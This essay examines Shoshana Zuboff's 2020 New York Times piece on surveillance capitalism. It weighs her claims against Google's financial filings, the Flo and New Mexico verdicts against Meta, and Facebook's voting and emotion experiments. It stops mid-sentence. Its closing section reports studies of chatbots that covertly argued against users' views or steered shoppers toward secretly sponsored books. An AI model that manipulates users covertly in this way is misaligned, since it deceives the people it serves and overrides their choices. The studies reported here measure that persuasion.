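# Shoshana Zuboff's "You Are Now Remotely Controlled" (New York Times, 2020)

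## What does the essay argue, and on what ideas does it rest?

"You Are Now Remotely Controlled" is an opinion essay by Shoshana Zuboff (2020), professor emerita at Harvard Business School. The New York Times published it online on 24 January 2020 and, two days later, on the front page of the Sunday Review, the paper's weekend opinion section, as "The Known Unknown". Zuboff argues that a few technology companies, Google first among them, have built a business on knowing far more about people than people know about the companies. She says this knowledge now lets the companies steer behavior, and that only new law can stop them from doing so.

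Most of the essay's ideas come from Zuboff's 2019 book, *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*. Surveillance capitalism is her name for an economic system that takes private human experience as free raw material, turns it into data and sells predictions of behavior. *High tech is watching you*, Laidler's (2019) interview with her for the Harvard Gazette, says she coined the term in 2014. She told him that the first online businesses had already seemed more interested in tracking cookies and advertising than in serving individual customers, and that by 2007 she thought she was seeing a new variant of capitalism. She objects to this economic logic and thinks the same digital tools could serve quite different ends.

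The Times almost certainly ran *You Are Now Remotely Controlled* (2020) as part of its Privacy Project, since the essay's closing line sends readers to the Twitter account @privacyproject. The Opinion section and the newsroom began that months-long project together on 10 April 2019, according to the Online Journalism Awards' *The Privacy Project*. The tracking site News Sniffer logged three later changes to the essay, at least one of which affected its meaning. For about four hours, readers saw a sentence in which existing privacy and antitrust laws "will be wholly adequate" to the problem, the reverse of what Zuboff meant, until the paper restored the missing word "neither". A later copy, with the print date at its foot, makes the same argument as the corrected text.

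### The line that nobody drew

Zuboff opens with a 1997 Federal Trade Commission (FTC) hearing on privacy. Industry executives told the commissioners that companies could regulate themselves. Civil libertarians warned of a threat to individual freedom, and one asked whether people would become "chattel for commerce". A commissioner asked where to draw the line. Zuboff argues that nobody ever drew it, and that surveillance capitalism developed without that limit.

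The event was a public workshop that the FTC held from 10 to 13 June 1997. The Times report that Zuboff quotes covers the opening day, which dealt with "look-up services", commercial databases for tracing people, rather than web platforms. Benton's *F.T.C. Opens Hearings on Computers' Threat to Privacy and Liberty*, a digest of the Times report, lists date of birth, magazine subscription, medical condition and political contribution among the ways to search for a person. The speakers on the FTC's agenda included an executive of the data company LEXIS-NEXIS. Google's founders incorporated their company more than a year later, in September 1998.

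Web tracking came up on the next two days. Cranor's (1997) *Notes from the FTC Public Workshop on Consumer Information Privacy* describes one advertising firm that helped its clients match the names and addresses of site visitors with other databases, and another that used numbered cookies to show returning visitors a new ad. The second firm's representative thought that following one person across the whole web would involve an unwieldy amount of data, but others doubted that this would be true for long. The advocate Janlori Goldman objected, much as Zuboff does, that privacy "shouldn't be about trading your privacy for a benefit". But the participants did not divide into two camps as neatly as Zuboff's opening suggests. Goldman also praised self-regulation as a way to find out what works before writing laws. Jerry Berman of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group,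 thought legislation premature, while the editor of *Privacy Times* wanted it immediately.

According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *FTC looks into regulating database 'look-up' services*, members of both houses of Congress had introduced bills to stop such services from giving out more than a name, address and telephone number, but neither became law. Congress passed a statute protecting children under 13 in 1998, but it passed no general law on commercial data about adults, so the essay's opening claim that the line was never drawn is mostly right.

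### Privacy as a collective good

Zuboff argues that this happened because people believed privacy is private, so that each person could separately trade a little data for a useful service. She gives the example of Delta Air Lines, which offered face scans at the Atlanta airport. Delta reported that 98 percent of nearly 25,000 weekly customers accepted, saving an average of two seconds each at boarding. The trade looks harmless only when each passenger is considered alone, because facial recognition depends on a supply of faces and the finished systems are used on people who never agreed to anything. Zuboff cites a Microsoft database of 10 million images whose users included two Chinese companies that supplied equipment to officials in Xinjiang, where the state monitors the Uighur population. She concludes that privacy is a collective good, on which self-determination and therefore democracy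 depend.

The reasoning is familiar from pollution, where a deal that suits both parties can still harm a third. Zuboff's example fits it badly. By her own account, the images in the database came from the internet without anyone's knowledge, so the people in them never made the private choice whose public harm she wants to demonstrate. The case illustrates a different wrong, taking without consent. Stronger consent rules would help against that, but they would do nothing about a plane full of passengers who gladly agree. The same tension appears in her remedies, one of which returns the choice to the individual.

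Zuboff calls the result epistemic inequality, the gap between what people can learn and what companies can learn about them. She models it on economic inequality. Industrial society was organized around a division of labor, and its politics centered on who owned the means of production. She argues that a "division of learning" now organizes digital society, where politics will center on who gets to know what. She puts the issue as three questions: "Who knows? Who decides who knows? Who decides who decides who knows?"

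The three questions are about different things, which ten years of one person's searches can illustrate. The first is about knowledge. Google has the full record, and the person remembers a fraction of it. The second is about authority. Google decides whether the person, an advertiser or a university may see the record, or anything the company has inferred from it. The third is about power, or where Google got that authority. No American legislature granted it; Google claimed it, and no law prevented this. A download button could change the answer to the first question, but changing the answer to the third takes legislation, which is why the essay ends with a demand for law and says little about privacy settings.

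*Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action*, Zuboff's 2019 article in *New Labor Forum*, makes a related point about "decision rights", the rights to choose what to disclose and what to keep secret. On this view, privacy has moved rather than eroded, and the companies now have a great deal of it.

### From leftover data to a market in predictions

The same article gives a fuller account than the essay of how the system began. Google's search engine produced data logs as a by-product from the start, and the company came to use them to improve search. Zuboff describes this as a closed loop because the value users put in came back to them as better results. Then the dot-com crash brought pressure from investors, and in 2001, by Zuboff's account, Google also began using the logs to match ads to the people most likely to respond to them. She calls such data "behavioral surplus,"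 meaning data about users that is not needed to run or improve the service and is kept for prediction. People give much of it away without knowing. The essay's examples include the exclamation points in a post, the color saturation of a photo and the stoop of a walker's shoulders.

Companies use artificial intelligence to turn the surplus into predictions, which they sell to other businesses in what Zuboff calls human futures markets, above all targeted advertising. In her account, users are the source of the raw material.

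The "futures market" is a metaphor that doesn't quite fit the actual contracts. Google described its terms in *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, which it filed before selling shares to the public in 2004. Advertisers at first paid each time their ad appeared, but from early 2002 AdWords, Google's self-service ad program, charged them only when somebody clicked. On those terms an advertiser pays for a click that has already happened rather than for a forecast, and if Google guesses wrong about the user, Google has wasted the space. This doesn't defeat the argument, since a company that earns nothing from bad guesses has every reason to collect whatever improves them. Still, "selling predictions" is Zuboff's interpretation of the trade, not a literal description of what advertisers buy.

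According to the essay's subtitle, surveillance capitalists also "control the science and the scientists". Zuboff says they have most of the world's largest computer networks and data centers, along with undersea cables and advanced chips, and describes a race to hire the roughly 10,000 specialists who can work with data on this scale. Her main statistic is that 57 percent of American computer science PhD graduates in 2016 took jobs in industry, while 11 percent became tenure-track faculty. The claim matters because the public gains little from access to data without independent experts to interpret it.

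The statistic is too weak to support that claim. It shows only that 57 percent of one year's graduates went to work for companies of some kind. "Industry" covers every private employer, including the start-ups and older companies that Zuboff says the giants are pushing aside, and computer science is much broader than data science. A single year can't show a trend, and a low share of tenure-track posts may reflect how few of them universities advertise. Better evidence would be the share of machine learning graduates whom Google, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft hired over a decade, and what those people were then free to publish.

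### What the 3,590 percent measures

Zuboff uses the term "surveillance dividend" for the extra revenue and investor value that companies gain by adopting surveillance capitalism. She measures it by the growth in Google's revenues, which rose by 3,590 percent between 2000 and 2004.

The essay's figure of 3,590 percent is correct for Google's revenue growth from 2001 to 2004, but the essay starts the period in 2000. Google reported revenue of $19.108 million for 2000 and $86.426 million for 2001 in its 2004 filing, and $3,189.223 million for 2004 in its annual report for 2005. Growth from 2001 is therefore (3,189.223 − 86.426) ÷ 86.426 = 35.90, or 3,590 percent, while growth from 2000 is (3,189.223 − 19.108) ÷ 19.108 = 165.9, or about 16,590 percent. Zuboff had the years right in the *New Labor Forum* article, so this looks like a slip made in condensing, and it understates her case.

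The figure also depends on which revenue is counted. Advertising revenue grew faster than total revenue, since it made up only 77 percent of the total in 2001. Subtracting the $1,228.7 million of 2004 revenue that Google paid to websites that carried its ads or sent it searches would lower the figure.

| Measure | Starting figure | 2004 figure | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue, from 2000 | $19.1 million | $3,189.2 million | about 16,590% |
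| Total revenue, from 2001 | $86.4 million | $3,189.2 million | 3,590% |
| Advertising revenue only, from 2001 | about $66.5 million | $3,143.3 million | about 4,600% |
| Total revenue from 2001, less payments to partners in 2004 | $86.4 million | $1,960.5 million | about 2,200% |

Google grew enormously by any of these measures, but the growth alone doesn't show that behavioral surplus caused it. A dividend in Zuboff's sense is what Google earned with behavioral surplus minus what it would have earned without it. She counts all of the growth as the dividend, which in effect assumes that Google would not have grown at all without the surplus.

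That is hard to believe. Google introduced its first ads in early 2000 and matched them to the words of the search. When somebody types "running shoes", Google can show an ad for shoes without using their history or any hidden signals. Google attributed its growth from 2003 to 2005 mainly to more paid clicks and more ads displayed, with little change in the average fee. It traced the extra clicks to heavier traffic, more partner sites, more advertisers and "certain improvements in the monetization of traffic". Behavioral surplus fits most obviously under those improvements.

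The behavioral logs may still have added a lot to Google's revenue. Google said its revenue depended partly on how often people clicked on ads, past clicks can help predict future ones, and ads that work attract more advertisers. A company is also unlikely to be candid about data when it describes itself to investors. Zuboff cites the former Google executive Douglas Edwards, who wrote that co-founder Larry Page opposed anything that might "stir the privacy pot". But measuring the dividend would require comparing ads chosen with and without the logs for the same searches, which can't be done from annual revenue figures.

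The term also covers how Google's success changed what investors expected and drew other industries into the same business. The essay's example is Ford, which an analyst thought "could make a fortune monetizing data". This is decent evidence that the prospect of profit was attractive, but it doesn't show that Ford made any money this way.

### From watching to steering

In Zuboff's account, competition then drives companies through three stages. First, they need more data to improve their predictions, so collecting it on a larger scale gives them an advantage (economies of scale). When volume is no longer enough, they need more kinds of data (economies of scope). They move beyond the web into homes, cars and bodies and, Zuboff adds in the 2019 article, deeper into the person, through voice, gait and signs of emotion. Finally, they discover that the surest way to predict an action is to help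 bring it about, and they profit from intervening in behavior so that their predictions come true (economies of action).

A company might expect a commuter to buy coffee on the way to work. It can improve that prediction with a longer record of purchases (scale) or with the phone's location (scope). It can also make the prediction more likely to come true by sending a discount as the commuter reaches the corner. Zuboff calls this change a shift from monitoring to actuation, a phrase she takes from engineers. In a boiler, for example, monitoring means reading the pressure with a sensor, and actuation means using an actuator to open the valve.

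At this point unequal knowledge becomes unequal power. Zuboff calls it instrumentarian power, which shapes behavior through digital devices and services rather than force or terror. In a June 2019 essay for *Time*, she contrasted it with the world of George Orwell's *1984*, where Big Brother wanted to possess each soul from within. The networks she calls "Big Other" work regardless of what people believe, as long as people live in ways that the sensors can register.

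Zuboff grants that advertisers have always tried to change what people do, but argues that an infrastructure that watches and adjusts continuously, automatically and well beyond advertising is new. That is a reasonable description of the machinery. But the last stage of her sequence, economies of action, requires proof that the interventions work. The earlier stages don't, because a company can gather more data, and more kinds of it, without changing anyone's behavior. The word "controlled" in the title implies that the interventions work rather well. A source in her 2019 article, the chief data scientist of a drugstore chain, was more modest, telling her that the technology can make people do things, "even if it's just five percent of people". Influencing five percent of a national chain's customers could be worth a fortune, but it would leave the other 95 percent unaffected. The essay's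 claim of control therefore depends on its examples of influence, chiefly Facebook's experiments on its users and the game Pokémon Go.

Zuboff then turns from power over individuals to democracy. She argues that people who are steered without their knowledge lose the autonomy that self-government requires, and that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica showed the commercial methods would work just as well in politics. She denies that any of this was inevitable. Lawmakers held back partly because the September 2001 attacks turned Washington's attention from online privacy to surveillance, and partly because the industry had two persuasive arguments.

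Zuboff answers two arguments against regulation. The first is that it would slow innovation. She replies that governments have done much to produce innovation and that economic research suggests a lack of it at companies like Google. The claim about Google is hard to reconcile with her earlier list of the advanced chips and "frontier machine intelligence" that the same companies built. The second argument is that people use these services because they value them. She calls this a market failure, because people have no comparable alternatives and do not know what happens to their data. Her evidence is a Pew Research Center survey in which 81 percent of Americans thought the potential risks of companies' data collection outweighed the benefits. Someone can hold that opinion and still value the search engine, so the survey does not establish coercion, but it does make it hard to describe users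 as content with the exchange. Zuboff concludes that existing privacy and antitrust laws will not be enough. She asks lawmakers to create epistemic rights, meaning legal rights to decide whether one's experience becomes data and who may know it, and to ban human futures markets.

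## Were data taken in secret, and were people misled about it?

Zuboff's claims about secret collection are easier to check than her claims about control. Proving that an ad changed somebody's behavior takes an experiment, but a tester can see what an app sends and to whom by monitoring a phone's traffic. Since the essay appeared, two American juries have heard evidence about Facebook's handling of data and found against the company, now called Meta.

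### What Flo sent to Facebook

The essay's most useful example comes from the Wall Street Journal's tests of several phone apps. Zuboff reports that Facebook was receiving heart rates from a heart monitor app, signs of interest in particular properties from Realtor.com, and menstrual cycle data from the period tracker Flo, all without the users' knowledge.

Flo's data traveled through a software development kit, a ready-made component that developers build into their own app. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Amended Order re Post-Trial Motions* (2025) describes Facebook's kit, which any developer could download. It collected statistics on how people used an app, which can show which features are popular or broken and help improve ad campaigns. The kit did nothing until the app triggered it, and the app's developers decided which events to log and what to call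 them.

New users of Flo had to complete a survey on whether they wanted to get pregnant or just track their cycle, when their last period had started, how long their periods and cycles usually lasted, and what year they were born. According to the users who later sued, Flo logged information about menstruation and pregnancy as "Custom Events", which the kit sent to Facebook. A similar kit from Google sent the information to Google.

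Flo had promised to keep this information confidential, but its own developers chose the events that sent it to Facebook. The Federal Trade Commission investigated this sharing and reached a settlement with Flo in 2021. When Zuboff writes that companies "secretly hunted and captured" such data, she leaves out the app maker's part. But Judge James Donato, who heard the users' case, found that their evidence could show that Meta and Google used the data for their own commercial gain and tried to keep collecting it after Flo sought to remove the kits. Facebook did not need any of this data to run a social network, so all of it was what Zuboff calls behavioral surplus.

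### A wiretap law from 1967

The claim against Meta covered people who entered menstruation or pregnancy information into Flo while living in California between 1 November 2016 and 28 February 2019, six days after the Wall Street Journal published its findings. On 1 August 2025, after deliberating for about three hours, the jury unanimously found that Meta had violated the California Invasion of Privacy Act by eavesdropping on or recording users' communications with the app without their consent.

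California passed that law to stop people from secretly recording telephone calls. Bloomberg Law's *Meta's Health Privacy Trial Loss Spotlights Power of Wiretapping* (2025) describes Meta's two main defenses. Meta argued that it never eavesdropped, because Flo recorded the answers itself and then separately sent on data that was not sensitive. It also argued that users had agreed to its broad privacy terms, which allow extensive tracking across the internet. The jury rejected both defenses. Before the trial, the defendants had also argued that news coverage told users what was happening, but Donato noted that they had not tried to show that many of the users had read it. In September 2025 he refused to overturn the verdict.

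Google and the analytics firm Flurry settled before the trial, and Flo settled during it. They agreed to pay a total of $59.5 million, according to *Frasco v. Flo Health Inc*, a case page from Labaton Keller Sucharow, one of the firms representing the users. The page listed a settlement hearing for 29 October 2026. Law360's *Judge 'Put Off' By Atty Fee Bid In $59.5M Menstrual App Deal* reports that the judge said he would give final approval. All three companies deny wrongdoing, and the *flo app class action settlement notice* says the court has not decided whether they did anything wrong, so the only finding of wrongdoing is the verdict against Meta.

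How much Meta will pay is undecided. The law sets damages of $5,000 per violation, and the users' lawyer told Donato that the class might include 1.6 million people, which would come to $8 billion if each person counted as one violation. Bloomberg Law's *Flo Privacy Suit May Cost Meta Billions as Judge Backs Users* (2025) reported that Donato leaned toward the users' plan for damages at a hearing on 30 September 2025 but did not rule. Labaton Keller Sucharow's page, updated nine months later, lists no award against Meta. Meta was already preparing an appeal, according to Grande's *Meta Set To Appeal Flo Privacy Verdict As Users Seek Billions* (2025).

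The verdict strongly supports the facts of Zuboff's example, but it is much less clear how typical Flo was. Reproductive health data is especially sensitive, and one privacy lawyer told Bloomberg Law that the case was "a kind of unique situation". Other courts have ruled both for and against companies over similar tools. In 2025, a federal judge rejected a wiretap claim against the insurer Prudential, ruling that the company could not have "read" what people typed into a web form while recording it. In October 2026, drivers lost another claim because they had not shown that Meta received anything personal or embarrassing, according to Law360's *Meta Beats Calif. Drivers' DMV Data Collection Suit*. A month later, Law360's *Meta Users Win Class Cert. In Pixel Healthcare Data Suit* reports, Facebook users who say Meta collected health information from healthcare providers' websites won the right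 to sue as a group, though that ruling did not decide the merits of their claim.

### Faces from the internet

Unlike Flo's users, who knew they were giving their answers to somebody, the people in Microsoft's database of 10 million face images did not know they were providing data at all. Zuboff relies here on the Financial Times. Microsoft supposedly limited the database to academic research, but by her account its users included IBM and the American and Chinese militaries, as well as the two suppliers to officials in Xinjiang.

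If that account is right, Microsoft wronged these people without breaking any promise to them, since they may never have dealt with the company. But this is an odd example of surveillance capitalism. The images were used to train facial recognition software, and Zuboff doesn't claim that Microsoft sold predictions about the people in them. A university that gave away the same database would have wronged them in the same way. Banning human futures markets would therefore do little about this wrong, but the right she proposes over the use of one's own face would address it directly.

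### "The future is private"

Zuboff also accuses the companies of gaslighting, which usually means making people doubt what they can see for themselves. Her main example is from 2019. On 30 April, Mark Zuckerberg told Facebook's annual developer conference that "the future is private". A few weeks later, a Facebook lawyer trying to stop a privacy lawsuit by users argued in federal court in California that people who use Facebook give up, "as a matter of law", any reasonable claim to privacy there.

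The contrast is embarrassing, but the statements don't strictly contradict each other. Zuckerberg was talking about the future, and the lawyer was defending what the company had already done. Lawyers also use whatever arguments the law allows, including ones their clients would never use in advertising. But this argument was strikingly broad. If merely using Facebook ended any reasonable expectation of privacy, restricting every post would not have strengthened a user's case in court. Donato took a narrower approach in the Flo case, where the users' expectations were based on what Flo had told them.

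Zuboff's second pair is about Google, whose chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote in the Times in May 2019 that "privacy cannot be a luxury good". Five months later, Google contractors turned out to be offering homeless people of color in an Atlanta park $5 gift cards in return for face scans. The offer looks exploitative, though the contractors were paying for the scans. Whether they deceived people depends on what they told them, which Zuboff doesn't report.

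### New Mexico's case against Meta

Two well-chosen pairs of quotations can't establish that a company misled the public. New Mexico had far more evidence in its case against Meta. The state's attorney general sued in 2021, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, and on 25 September 2026 a jury found that 26 of 29 statements by the company and its leaders were misleading. On 21 October, Judge Francis Mathew ordered Meta to pay the state $25 billion.

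Hendricks (2026) reports in *'No corporation is too powerful'* that Mathew found Facebook kept making promises after its own employees had warned that it couldn't keep them. It had promised to tell users when apps misused their data, but then notified them about two apps out of thousands. Apps linked to misuse had accessed the data of at least 1.1 million New Mexicans. Mathew also quoted a private email in which Zuckerberg wrote that users should have a chance to change their privacy settings, "but obviously don't encourage it".

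The $25 billion is a poor measure of the deception. The state argued that each time a New Mexican might have seen a misleading statement was a separate violation, and the jury multiplied the statements by their potential audience. The result was more than 43 million violations in a state of 2.1 million people, or about 21 for every resident, including those who didn't use Facebook. At the legal maximum of $5,000 each, the penalty would have been about $219.5 billion. Mathew cut it to roughly $570 per violation. The statements also weren't all about privacy. The Dispute Index's *Meta disputes New Mexico's $25 billion Facebook penalty* (2026) notes that they were made from 2010 to 2021 and also covered misinformation, hate speech and whether Facebook enforced its rules equally.

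Meta replies that the state proved no harm. Its lawyer Matt Nicholson told the court that the jury "didn't make findings that any New Mexican heard or saw these statements", according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026). Meta proposed a penalty of $345 million to $3.45 billion, according to Law360's *Judge Should Penalize Meta $40B In Latest Trial, NM Argues*, while the state wanted $35 billion to $40 billion. After the order, Meta's chief legal officer called the lawsuit an attempt to "impose a tax on speech", and the company told ABC News, in *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for violating consumer protection* (2026), that it would appeal. The attorney general thinks an appeal could take three or four years, with interest running at 15 percent a year.

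Meta may well get the penalty reduced. In *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* (Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026), legal experts said its weakest point was counting people who may never have seen a statement. One of them, Eric Goldman of Santa Clara University, asked how many times the same company can dupe a single person. Even if the penalty is reduced, the finding that the statements were misleading will stand unless Meta also gets the verdict overturned. Meta's complaint is also hard to reconcile with the Flo case, where the defendants relied on news articles without showing that users had read them.

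It matters to Zuboff's argument, though, whether anyone believed the statements, since she claims that people use these services partly because they don't know what happens to their data. New Mexico showed that Facebook gave people misleading information, but not how many of them would have left if they had known the truth.

### Did people accept the exchange?

A defender of the companies could grant all of this and still argue that people know roughly what they are giving up and think the service is worth it. The New Mexico figures give this some support. In 2020, two years after the Cambridge Analytica scandal became public, the state had 1.4 million active Facebook users, about two thirds of its population. They may have been content with the exchange, or they may have disliked how Facebook used their data but found it hard to leave because their friends and relatives were there.

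Zuboff's essay includes a figure for each side. Ninety-eight percent of Delta's Atlanta passengers opted into face scans, and 81 percent of Americans told Pew that the risks of companies' data collection outweighed the benefits. These figures are compatible, since the same person could easily have accepted the scan and agreed with the 81 percent. The Delta figure records what people did about one scan by one company, for a purpose they could see. Pew asked for a general opinion about companies and data, and respondents had nothing to give up or gain by their answer.

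Delta's figure is good evidence that most people will accept a visible trade when it seems harmless, but weaker evidence of how much they wanted it. Each passenger saved only two seconds, although Delta said the savings added up to nine minutes on a wide-body aircraft. Many people may have accepted because refusing at a busy gate was more trouble. Nor does the figure justify what happened with Flo, whose users had no chance to refuse because nobody told them plainly that Facebook would receive their answers.

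Zuboff relies too heavily on the 2019 Pew survey. She says it suggests that the companies succeed through "coercion and obfuscation", but these are separate charges and the evidence for them is uneven. There is strong evidence of obfuscation in particular cases. Flo's users could in principle have compared period trackers and chosen the most private one, but comparing apps doesn't help when an app's promise of confidentiality is false. Zuckerberg's email also suggests obfuscation, since a company confident that its users were happy with their settings would have had little reason to avoid encouraging them to check those settings.

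The case for coercion is much weaker. Zuboff says that people have no comparable alternatives, which is plausible for a social network that all of a user's relatives use, but less so for a period tracker. To establish coercion, she would need to show that people who understood the exchange wanted to leave but had no comparable alternative, which neither the 98 percent figure nor the 81 percent figure measures.

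## Do the examples show that behavior was controlled?

Zuboff claims in her title that people are controlled, and she supports this with six examples. Only the two Facebook experiments had control groups, which matter because most people who see a message would have done the same thing without it. Flo's users lost control of their data, but nobody has shown that this changed what they did.

### The voting message

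On 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, Facebook tested whether a message could raise turnout. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) reports that the test covered every adult in the United States who visited the site that day. About 60 million of them saw a message at the top of their News Feed, the main page of friends' posts. It encouraged them to vote and included a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button, a count of people who had clicked it and pictures of up to six friends who had done so. Another 611,000 people saw the message without the pictures, and 613,000 saw no message.

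The researchers then checked 6.3 million users against public voting records. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw their friends' faces than among people who saw nothing. The message without the faces had no effect. So the message with faces got about four of every 1,000 people who saw it to vote, and didn't change whether the other 996 voted.

The effect is small, but an increase of 0.39 percentage points among 6.3 million people is about 24,600 votes. The voting records came from states with about 40 percent of the country's registered voters, so dividing by 0.40 gives a national estimate of roughly 61,000, close to the researchers' figure of 60,000. They estimated that the message also produced 280,000 votes among close friends of the people who saw it, for a total of 340,000, or 0.14 percent of the voting-age population.

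Most of that total therefore depends on the estimate for friends, which is less certain. Each close friend who received the message made a person about 0.22 points more likely to vote, an effect barely larger than chance alone would usually produce. Bond and colleagues also think it plausible that some of this influence happened face to face, away from Facebook.

Several of the same researchers repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election. In *Social influence and political mobilization*, Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017) found turnout of 74.08 percent with the messages and 73.91 percent without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After they adjusted for whether people had voted in 2010, the effect was 0.24 percentage points and unlikely to be due to chance. They estimated that the messages led to 270,000 extra votes in all.

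There is a better argument for Zuboff's concern than the one she makes in the essay. Bond and colleagues point out that George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. Facebook's message urged everyone to vote and the company chose the groups at random, so the experiment had no obvious partisan effect. But a company that knew people's politics could show such a message to only one side. If the message raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points, showing it to about 138,000 of a candidate's supporters would produce 537 extra votes.

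Zuboff says that Facebook "planted subliminal cues" in its voting experiment. A subliminal cue is one that people don't consciously notice, but this message was at the top of the page, and one in five people who saw it with their friends' faces clicked the "I Voted" button. They didn't know they were in an experiment, which they joined "unwittingly", according to National Geographic's *A 61-million-person experiment on Facebook*, so Zuboff could accurately have called the experiment "undisclosed". Her other description, that Facebook manipulated social comparisons, fits much better, since the message worked only when it included friends.

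### The emotion experiment

Facebook's experiment on emotion was indeed hidden from the people in it. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes how Facebook left some posts by friends out of the News Feeds of 689,003 people for a week in January 2012. Some people saw fewer posts with positive words, and others saw fewer with negative words. Each time a person viewed their feed, each such post had between a 10 and a 90 percent chance of being left out, though it stayed on the friend's own page. Comparison groups lost a similar share of posts at random.

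When Facebook hid positive posts, the share of positive words in what people wrote fell by 0.1 percentage points, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. Hiding negative posts reduced the share of negative words by 0.07 points and raised that of positive words by 0.06. The largest of these effects was 0.02 standard deviations, a tenth of what psychologists conventionally call a small effect. About 620,000 people wrote 122 million words during the week-long experiment, or just under 200 words each, so a fall of 0.1 points is about one fewer positive word for every five people over the week.

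Kramer and colleagues defend the result by pointing to its scale, estimating that even their smallest effect would have amounted to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across Facebook in early 2013. That may be true, but they measured words, while Zuboff says the experiment made people "feel sadder or happier". The researchers never asked anyone how they felt. Someone whose friends all seem to be having a bad week might hold back a cheerful post out of tact. The researchers argue that people weren't simply copying their friends, because hiding negative posts also led to more positive words, but tact could explain that too.

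People also wrote about 3 percent less when Facebook hid positive posts. This drop was much bigger than the change in tone, and it was unwelcome for a company that depends on people posting.

The experiment is much better evidence of secrecy than of control. Facebook treated acceptance of its general data policy as informed consent. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, wrote that Facebook may not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out. But the federal rules on human research did not bind Facebook, he wrote, because it was a private company, so Zuboff's complaint about the lack of law is fair here.

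### Access to a teenager's mood

In 2017, The Australian obtained a Facebook document about 6.4 million young Australians and New Zealanders. Zuboff quotes executives who wrote that Facebook could monitor posts, pictures and activity in real time to work out when young people felt "stressed", "useless" or like "a failure", and when they needed a "confidence boost". Facebook replied that it had no tools for targeting people by emotional state and that nobody had used the analysis to target ads. A former product manager accused the company of "lying through its teeth".

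Sarah Wynn-Williams, who joined Facebook in 2011 and worked on policy there, contradicted the denial in her written answers to a US Senate subcommittee, *Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams* (2025). She said that emotional targeting was "widespread throughout my years at Meta". By her account, the company identified teenagers in a fragile state by combining data it bought from brokers with what people posted, deleted and said in private conversations.

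Detecting a mood, selling access to people in that mood and getting them to buy something are separate achievements, and the evidence for each is different. The evidence for detection includes the leaked document and a Facebook patent application, cited by Wynn-Williams, for determining personality traits, including emotional stability, from what people write. But a patent application doesn't show that a method works, and a stable personality trait is different from a temporary feeling of failure.

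Wynn-Williams says Meta "sold access to those teens to advertisers for profit". She spent a lot of time with the company's top executives, so her word deserves weight against Facebook's. However, her answers don't name an advertiser or a campaign. She cites a 2016 guide that told brands how to "tap into emotions", but advising a brand to make emotional ads is very different from selling it access to unhappy teenagers.

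Zuboff writes that Facebook matches ads to each mood "for the maximum probability of guaranteed sales", but neither she nor Wynn-Williams gives sales figures or any other evidence about purchases. Selling advertisers access to a miserable 14-year-old would be wrong even if the ads failed. It would show what the company was willing to do, but it wouldn't show that the company could control what the teenager bought.

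### Pokémon Go, brand loyalty and Cambridge Analytica

Pokémon Go, a phone game whose developer began inside Google, sends players around real streets to catch imaginary creatures. Businesses including McDonald's and Starbucks paid for "footfall", Zuboff says, much as online advertisers pay for clicks. Players would have known they were in a McDonald's, though many may not have known that McDonald's was paying for the visit. This is her closest example of economies of action, since somebody earned money when people physically moved. But some of the paid visits may have happened anyway. A player who always had lunch there counts as much as one who crossed town for a creature, and Zuboff cites no comparison with similar restaurants that didn't pay. Players had also chosen a game designed to send them places, so it seems odd to call this herding.

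Another leaked document, from 2018, describes Facebook's "loyalty prediction", a service that identified people "at risk" of switching brands so that an advertiser could reach them first. People would see the ad but not the prediction behind it. Zuboff is struck by the scale of the system, which made more than six million predictions a second. That is about 520 billion a day, or roughly 250 for each of Facebook's two billion or so users at the time, so most were probably about small things, such as whether someone would click on a post. The figure measures computing capacity. To show control, Zuboff would need to know how often the loyalty predictions were right and how many customers stayed because of the ads.

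Cambridge Analytica is the best-known example and one of the weakest. Christopher Wylie, a former employee, said the firm took millions of people's Facebook profiles and built models to "target their inner demons". Those people could not see what the firm had inferred about them. But Wylie's statement describes the firm's method, not its results. The UK Information Commissioner, who regulates data protection, investigated the firm and reported to Parliament in October 2020. She found that it had relied mainly on familiar methods and widely available technology, that it had probably exaggerated how much data it held, and that its own staff had doubted the accuracy of its predictions. It is also unclear whether this kind of targeting adds much. In experiments by Argyle (2025), AI-written messages changed people's attitudes, but tailoring them to the individual made them little more persuasive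 than one generic message. Zuboff says that Cambridge Analytica used surveillance capitalism's "standard operating procedures". If so, doubts about how well its methods worked also apply to their commercial use.

### What later experiments add

In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 US Election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of political ads directly by removing them from some users' feeds. They studied about 37,000 Facebook users and 26,000 Instagram users, and removed the ads for a random subset during the six weeks before the vote. They found no detectable effect on turnout, opinions of the candidates, political knowledge or polarization. Campaigns had aimed most of the presidential ads at their own supporters, often to raise money, so the ads may have reached few people who needed persuading. The study didn't test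 commercial ads, but its result is hard to reconcile with Zuboff's picture of voters controlled by whoever holds their data.

A chatbot comes closer to the continuous, hidden influence she describes. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the last used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of stealth moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. The stealth chatbot did not raise the subject itself, so a less scrupulous company might get a larger effect by having it do so. Even one point would matter in a close election.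 Still, the hidden persuasion was far weaker than the open kind, whereas Zuboff's theory treats users' ignorance as a source of power.

A shopping study gives her better evidence. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book from a real catalog. The researchers had secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time.

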